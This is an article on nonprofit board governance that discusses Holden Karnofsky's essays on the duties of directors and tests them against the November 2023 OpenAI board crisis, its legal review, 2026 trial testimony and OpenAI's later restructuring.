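On everything else, Karnofsky wanted directors to stay out of the way. They could offer an opinion if they made clear that the CEO was free to ignore it. An organisation can go for years without a serious question about its CEO, so a good director may spend most of that time going along with the CEO but must still be ready to act when it matters. He thought this was a strange job and that dividing it up would help. One director might check the accounts, two might review part of the CEO's work, and a chair who isn't an employee could make sure someone does each task.

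Karnofsky's most important test for a director was whether they would get the CEO replaced if, and only if, that would be good for the mission. He worried mostly about directors protecting a bad CEO. He thought many directors cared little about the organisation and a lot about staying friends with its CEO, and he wanted fewer employees on boards because they report to the CEO they are supposed to judge. But he also wanted to keep out people who feel useless unless they are causing trouble.

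The test depends on directors agreeing about the mission. Karnofsky's example was a charity that exists to "help animals everywhere". One director might take this to mean helping as many animals as possible, which would favour chickens and fish, while another might want to keep helping the dogs and cats the charity has always helped. They could reach opposite conclusions about the same CEO, and each director could believe they had passed the test. Karnofsky saw this problem and wanted directors who understood the mission deeply, but deep understanding does not settle which director is right.

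Karnofsky thought most nonprofits chose directors for the wrong reasons, such as fame, fundraising ability, or expertise the nonprofit could get by hiring an adviser. He thought major funders could still be good directors if they cared enough about the mission to have difficult conversations with the CEO. Wise and Gooen were more cautious, because other directors and staff may not speak frankly in front of a funder.

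People also disagreed about how far a board should stay out of strategy. Grayden, an investor who had met more than 100 CEOs of large companies, agreed that judging the CEO comes first but thought the job was less binary than keeping or replacing them. None of those CEOs was good at everything, so a board can help a CEO notice weaknesses, build a team that makes up for them and concentrate on what matters. The founder of another nonprofit recommended John Carver's Policy Governance model, in which the board decides what the organisation should achieve, for whom, by when and at what cost, and leaves the methods to the CEO.

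Carver's model gives directors more influence over strategy than Karnofsky did, without asking them to manage anything. It also gives them a standard for judging the CEO, which Karnofsky's core duties require but don't provide. But directors have to know enough to set sensible goals. The same founder spent a lot of time keeping the board informed so that it could act quickly when a really important decision came up, perhaps once every three to five years.

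### The practices

Karnofsky ended with some habits he thought were useful, though he did not expect them to solve the whole problem. A very small nonprofit could skip most of them. If the worst an inattentive board could do is let the nonprofit waste a modest budget, a board of two or three people whom the founder trusts to fire him or her is probably enough.

A larger organisation could appoint a staff liaison, a director who talks to employees often and keeps what they say confidential if asked. Employees know much more than directors but tend to find them intimidating, so they don't tell them much. One commenter suggested that directors should also have confidential conversations with randomly chosen employees. This seems a good addition, since the people who approach a liaison may be unusually unhappy or unusually keen.

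Karnofsky also recommended regular CEO reviews, in which a director interviews the people who report to the CEO and combines their answers with evidence of what the organisation has achieved. Employees often hold back even when promised anonymity, but Karnofsky had found these reviews useful anyway. He also wanted boards to meet without the CEO or other employees, in closed sessions that the chair schedules in advance. If the chair instead asks whether anyone wants a closed session, a director who says yes appears to have a complaint.

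He was less sure about having directors review one another. It sounded sensible, but he had hardly seen anyone do it and knew of no version with a good record. Wise and Gooen suggested an easier option, giving directors fixed terms that the board can renew. The board then has to decide every few years whether each director should stay, which makes it less awkward to ask someone to leave.

Karnofsky wanted no more than about ten directors, because larger meetings are rarely productive. He wanted boards to treat each seat as scarce and ask whether a candidate is close to being one of the ten best people in the world for that board, not just whether the person is acceptable. This may be too much to hope for, since Wise and Gooen wrote that effective altruist organisations had trouble finding anyone suitable who was willing to serve, and that this was one of their main difficulties. They also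 mentioned an estimate that directors of an organisation with more than about five employees should give it at least two hours a month, much more than the few hours a year that Karnofsky had usually seen.

### How later advice used the essay

When Grayden wrote in October 2022, only two earlier posts on the Effective Altruism Forum were tagged for nonprofit governance. Grayden thought the movement neglected boards partly because it was young and had not yet had a scandal. That November, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder was one of the movement's largest donors. The forum's *Nonprofit governance* page now lists dozens of posts, many from the months after the collapse.

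Wise and Gooen wrote their advice as part of a project on reforming effective altruist organisations, and published it eight days before OpenAI's board fired Altman. They cited Karnofsky on closed sessions and shared his interest in getting information from staff to directors. But the people they consulted did not agree on an obvious set of reforms, so their advice had not become the standard reference Karnofsky wished someone would write.

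Michael Aird, another adviser whose guidance circulated among the same organisations, instead treated a board mainly as a source of advice and credibility. He looked first for directors who were very unlikely to use the board's legal powers harmfully, above all by trying to replace the CEO for bad reasons. This is the second half of Karnofsky's test, but a founder who selects only for it will end up with a board that never replaces a CEO.

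The best check on Karnofsky's description is Stephen Robcraft's *Unweirding Boards* (2025), which reports on interviews with about 30 founders, directors and employees of effective altruist organisations. The vast majority had had experiences like the ones in the essay. Robcraft did not present this as representative research, and spoke to few people from funders or large organisations. People with a troublesome board may also have been keener to talk. Still, these are independent accounts of the confusion Karnofsky described, including confusion about what a board is for.

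Some of Robcraft's interviews count against the advice to stay out of the way. One person complained of spending a lot of time answering the board's questions and getting little back. Robcraft also cited a survey by the research group Faunalytics, in which 60% of executive directors who had not founded their organisations said their board was not supportive enough. Leaders with good boards, though, said that having someone else watch over the organisation gave them peace of mind. In another post that December, the Good Governance Project offered free help with reviewing boards, recruiting directors and setting up CEO appraisals.

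David Manheim (2026), in *Who sets my org's agenda?*, described following Karnofsky's advice for a couple of years at ALTER, the small research nonprofit Manheim founded, and coming to disagree with part of it. After a good meeting, Manheim realised that the directors had asked sensible questions about the plans but had not compared them with alternatives. In a research group like ALTER, the founder is probably the right person to set priorities, but a hospital's board may need to do much more, and a community centre should take its direction largely from the people who use it. Manheim thought directors' wider knowledge was too valuable to use only for supervising a CEO. But Manheim also thought board work was a burden for a small organisation, and did not know how much effort to expect from directors.

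## November 2023: the OpenAI board crisis and new readings of the essays

On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors voted to fire Sam Altman. They said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. Within five days, almost all of the staff had threatened to leave, Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were off the board.

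### How the board reached a stalemate

Three of OpenAI's nine directors, Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd, left during 2023, and the others could not agree on replacements. That left three employees (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) and three outsiders (D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner). The outsiders' share of the votes had fallen from two-thirds to half.

In October, Toner and two co-authors published an academic paper that compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's decision to hold back its own chatbot. Altman objected, and Toner apologised to the board for not foreseeing how people might read it. The New Yorker reported that Altman then approached other directors one at a time about replacing her. When those directors spoke to each other, some felt he had misrepresented them as supporting the idea. A person familiar with Altman's side told the magazine that he had been "ham-fisted"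 but had not tried to manipulate anyone.

Toner's seat mattered because without her, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have had three votes out of five, enough to choose new directors. But Sutskever had turned against Altman, and as long as he stayed with the outside directors, they had four votes out of six. The four removed Altman as CEO and removed both him and Brockman from the board. They gave Altman no warning and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, almost none.

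The directors had reason to expect support. Time reported that senior leaders at OpenAI had told them they were worried about Altman's behaviour and its effect on the company's culture. But Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Under the settlement, D'Angelo stayed on the board, and Bret Taylor, a former co-CEO of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Altman returned as CEO but at first had no board seat.

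### The review and the testimony

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. The firm reviewed about 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews. It concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. It found that they removed him because of a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale also criticised the old board for acting hastily, without a full inquiry or letting Altman answer its concerns.

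OpenAI put Altman back on the board the same day and never released the full report. The review covered only the events around the firing, so it is weak evidence about complaints that went back much further.

More details about the firing emerged in the spring of 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit went to trial. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk accused Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying the nonprofit's mission. According to Robertson and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge, Toner testified that the firing began when Sutskever asked to talk and told her he had serious concerns about Altman. She said the board acted on a pattern of behaviour, including problems with honesty, rather than on any single thing Altman did.

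Reports differ on how long Sutskever had been preparing. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that he testified to spending about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying" for the directors. Bloomberg Government reported that he had been *thinking* about his concerns for about a year. If the second version is right, the other directors may have had much less time to consider the matter than he did.

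Mira Murati, the chief technology officer whom the board made interim CEO, testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported. McCauley told the court that the board had been hearing about a "toxic culture" in which others copied Altman's dishonesty. According to The Mendocino Voice, she also described growing doubts about whether the nonprofit was really overseeing the company it controlled. After the firing, she and other directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

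Altman testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", ABC7 News reported. He also criticised how the directors had handled his removal. Musk's lawyers wanted to discredit Altman, so they had good reason to present the most damaging of these stories, and the witnesses were recalling events from more than two years earlier. But Murati is hard to dismiss as a disappointed opponent, because she had supported his return in 2023.

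The advisory jury sided with OpenAI. The judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The ruling is little evidence of whether the directors were right to fire Altman, because Musk was suing over what had become of the nonprofit.

### Few readers went back to the essays

Very little of the extensive commentary on the crisis mentioned Karnofsky's essays. In the clearest exception, a commenter on the forum LessWrong praised the June essay and called it "relevant in 2023 because of a certain board-related brouhaha", but did not elaborate.

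Another comment in the same discussion argued that directors have little power. In normal times they can advise the CEO, and when the CEO leaves, they briefly have the important but narrow power to choose the next one. The commenter thought that even a mid-level employee often has more influence over an organisation's direction. The comment may well predate the OpenAI crisis, so it may not be a response to it. People had been debating the essay there since the summer of 2022, when gordonst (2022), for example, wrote that boards need information that doesn't reach them through the CEO and managers.

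People who later wrote about the essay at length, such as Robcraft in *Unweirding Boards*, mostly had much smaller organisations in mind. In *Who sets my org's agenda*, Manheim wrote that he had "control by default" as a founder, because he came up with most of the ideas and turned them into plans, while the board commented afterwards. Nobody had explicitly given him that authority. Altman's position at OpenAI was somewhat similar, though OpenAI was vastly bigger.

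### Arguments about seats and timing

Many people argued about the same questions as Karnofsky without citing him. On LessWrong, the commenter who explained the firing in the most detail saw it as a fight over who would appoint the next directors. The commenter thought both sides had put up with the deadlock because forcing a vote would have meant admitting they were at war. By this account, the other directors had good reason to trust Altman because he had helped create the structure that limited his power, so they were slow to notice that he had changed his mind. They acted at once when they had noticed and briefly had four votes.

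Someone else asked why there was any rush if Sutskever was secretly on Toner's side, since a vote to remove her would have failed. One answer was that the board never had two fixed camps. Altman and Brockman voted together, as did Toner and McCauley, while Sutskever and D'Angelo each decided independently. The majority depended on both of them, and it disappeared over a weekend.

People also disagreed about what else the directors could have done. A widely read account of the crisis argued that a board's only real move is to fire the CEO, and that a CEO who knows how disruptive this would be can bet that the board won't dare. Several readers were unconvinced and suggested that the four directors could have appointed sympathetic new directors, or called a meeting of all six and let Altman respond. The usual reply was that Altman would have kept trying to take control, or talked one of the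 four out of firing him.

The readers' case for appointing directors first is fairly strong, because two or three new outsiders would have made the board much less dependent on Sutskever. But finding them would have taken time, and Altman would have understood what was happening.

### What the 2017 board seat achieved

The crisis also revived the argument over Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum saw the grant as the start of a failed attempt to "play politics" with Altman. The critic argued that effective altruists gave him money and credibility in exchange for a board seat without good reason to trust him, then mostly avoided criticising him, and finally fired him without giving him a chance to explain. The critic wasn't sure whether the lesson was to play politics better or do less of it.

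The forum post *It is good for EA funders to have seats on boards* argues that it is normal in America for a large funder to have a board seat, and that a funder with one can ask questions when they matter and may not need to attach so many other conditions to the money. The post calls it reasonable for Open Philanthropy to have considered funding OpenAI to get a board seat, but accepts that people can disagree about whether this grant was worth it.

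Both sides have a point, but the firing is poor evidence for either. Karnofsky had left the board two years earlier, and there is no proof that he chose Toner or McCauley. If he helped bring Toner in, the seat provided one of the four votes for the firing, which is a lot of formal influence for $30 million. The seat then gave Open Philanthropy's critics a reason to blame the whole movement for what the board did. Any quieter influence Karnofsky had on safety between 2017 and 2021 is a separate matter, and almost nothing about it is public.

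The blogger Scott Alexander gave a more general reason for caution in a January 2024 essay, "Against Learning From Dramatic Events". He argued that if you already expected something to happen now and then, you should not change your views much when it does. After FTX collapsed in 2022, many people wanted boards that would stand up to a charismatic founder. A year later OpenAI's board did that, and many people concluded that it had been reckless. Someone who based their whole opinion of boards on the latest event would have reversed it within 12 months.

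### Karnofsky's description and the record

Karnofsky wrote the June essay more than a year before the crisis and did not mention OpenAI in it, so any comparison with OpenAI is the reader's interpretation. His account of a board's formal power fits the crisis well. Four people, none of whom owned the company, dismissed the head of one of the most valuable startups in the world, and the lawyers hired by their successors agreed that the four were entitled to do so.

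Karnofsky was also right about how little directors know. Toner learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter, and Robertson and Lopatto reported that this didn't surprise her because she was used to the board not being well informed. The information that led to the firing came from Sutskever and other senior people who chose to speak up. A director who regularly talked to staff, as Karnofsky suggested, might have learned it sooner.

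Such a director might have been even more useful for finding out what everybody else thought. The board heard from a few unhappy executives and seems to have had no idea that more than 700 employees would side with Altman. After the review, OpenAI set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline. It helps directors hear about misconduct, but they couldn't use it to find out whether the staff would accept a new CEO.

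The essay fits the facts best on who controls the board's membership. Karnofsky warned that a board can't supervise a CEO who controls who sits on it, and the directors feared exactly this in November. They had also let the problem grow. After Hoffman and Zilis left in the spring of 2023, the outsiders still had four votes to the employees' three, and could have filled a seat if they had agreed on someone. They lost this majority when Hurd left in the summer.

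Karnofsky's advice to ask whether a candidate was among the ten best people in the world for the job may have made that harder. The advice makes sense when a board is working well, but on a divided board, leaving a seat empty can be more dangerous than filling it with someone who is merely good.

Karnofsky wanted few employees on boards, and the evidence from the crisis is mixed. Sutskever was an employee, and without him the firing would not have happened. But he changed sides within days, when he faced the anger of the people he worked with. He also had a large financial stake in the company, which by May 2026 he put at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News. If neither Sutskever nor Brockman had been a director, the three outsiders could have outvoted Altman, and Sutskever could still have told them what he knew.

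The directors' conduct looks furthest from the advice on Hoffman's yellow light, a period of doubt about the CEO with a deadline and clear conditions for ending it. A yellow light seems well suited to a pattern of behaviour, as opposed to one shocking act, but there is no public sign that the board agreed on one. Sutskever had doubts for a year, and Altman apparently did not know his job was at risk until he lost it.

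But Hoffman's advice depends on the board being able to agree, and half of this board was Altman and two of his employees. Karnofsky recommended meetings of "the board minus employees", but at OpenAI that meeting would have had three people, one short of a majority. Telling Altman that he was on probation would also have given him time to look for the extra vote he needed. The directors probably had to secure their own majority before they could safely use a yellow light, and neither Hoffman nor Karnofsky discussed this.

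### Whether a board can make its decision stick

The most serious objection to the June essay is that the board's supposedly complete power lasted less than a week. Altman's supporters did not need to challenge the vote in court because employees could move to Microsoft, which already had access to much of OpenAI's technology. Many employees also expected to make a lot of money from a planned sale of their shares. One commenter concluded that Altman had been in control all along because he, unlike the directors, could take the staff and funding elsewhere.

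Karnofsky could fairly reply that he had described a director's duties without promising that directors who carried them out would win. He had also warned in the April essay that informal power can make an organisation work very differently from its written rules.

This reply is only partly convincing, because Karnofsky's main test for directors was whether they would *get the CEO replaced* when that would help the mission. Besides voting, the board needed to find a successor whom people would follow and give the staff a reason to accept the decision, and his list of good practices covers neither. The OpenAI directors reportedly cited legal reasons for saying so little, and one observer noticed that opinion moved in their favour each time a plausible explanation leaked. It is hard to know whether a full explanation on the first day would have been enough, given how much money the employees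 stood to lose.

Toner and McCauley drew a different lesson, arguing in The Economist in May 2024 that AI companies cannot be relied on to govern themselves when so much profit is at stake, and that governments need to regulate them. If they are right, better boards would still be worth having, but no bylaws would be enough without regulation.

### Who controls OpenAI's board now

OpenAI's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, formally kept control when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. It received about 26% of the new public benefit corporation, slightly less than Microsoft. The foundation controls the company through a special right to appoint its directors and remove them at any time, whatever the size of its stake. Musk had asked the court to undo the conversion and remove Altman and Brockman, so the dismissal of his claims left this arrangement in place.

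The foundation's directors choose their own successors, much as the old board did. In May 2026 Taylor chaired both the foundation and the company, ABC7 News reported. When the restructuring took effect, nearly all of the foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, so they would largely have to dismiss themselves to replace it. The attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated conditions before allowing the restructuring, including protections for the foundation's authority over safety. They can step in if OpenAI breaks those conditions.
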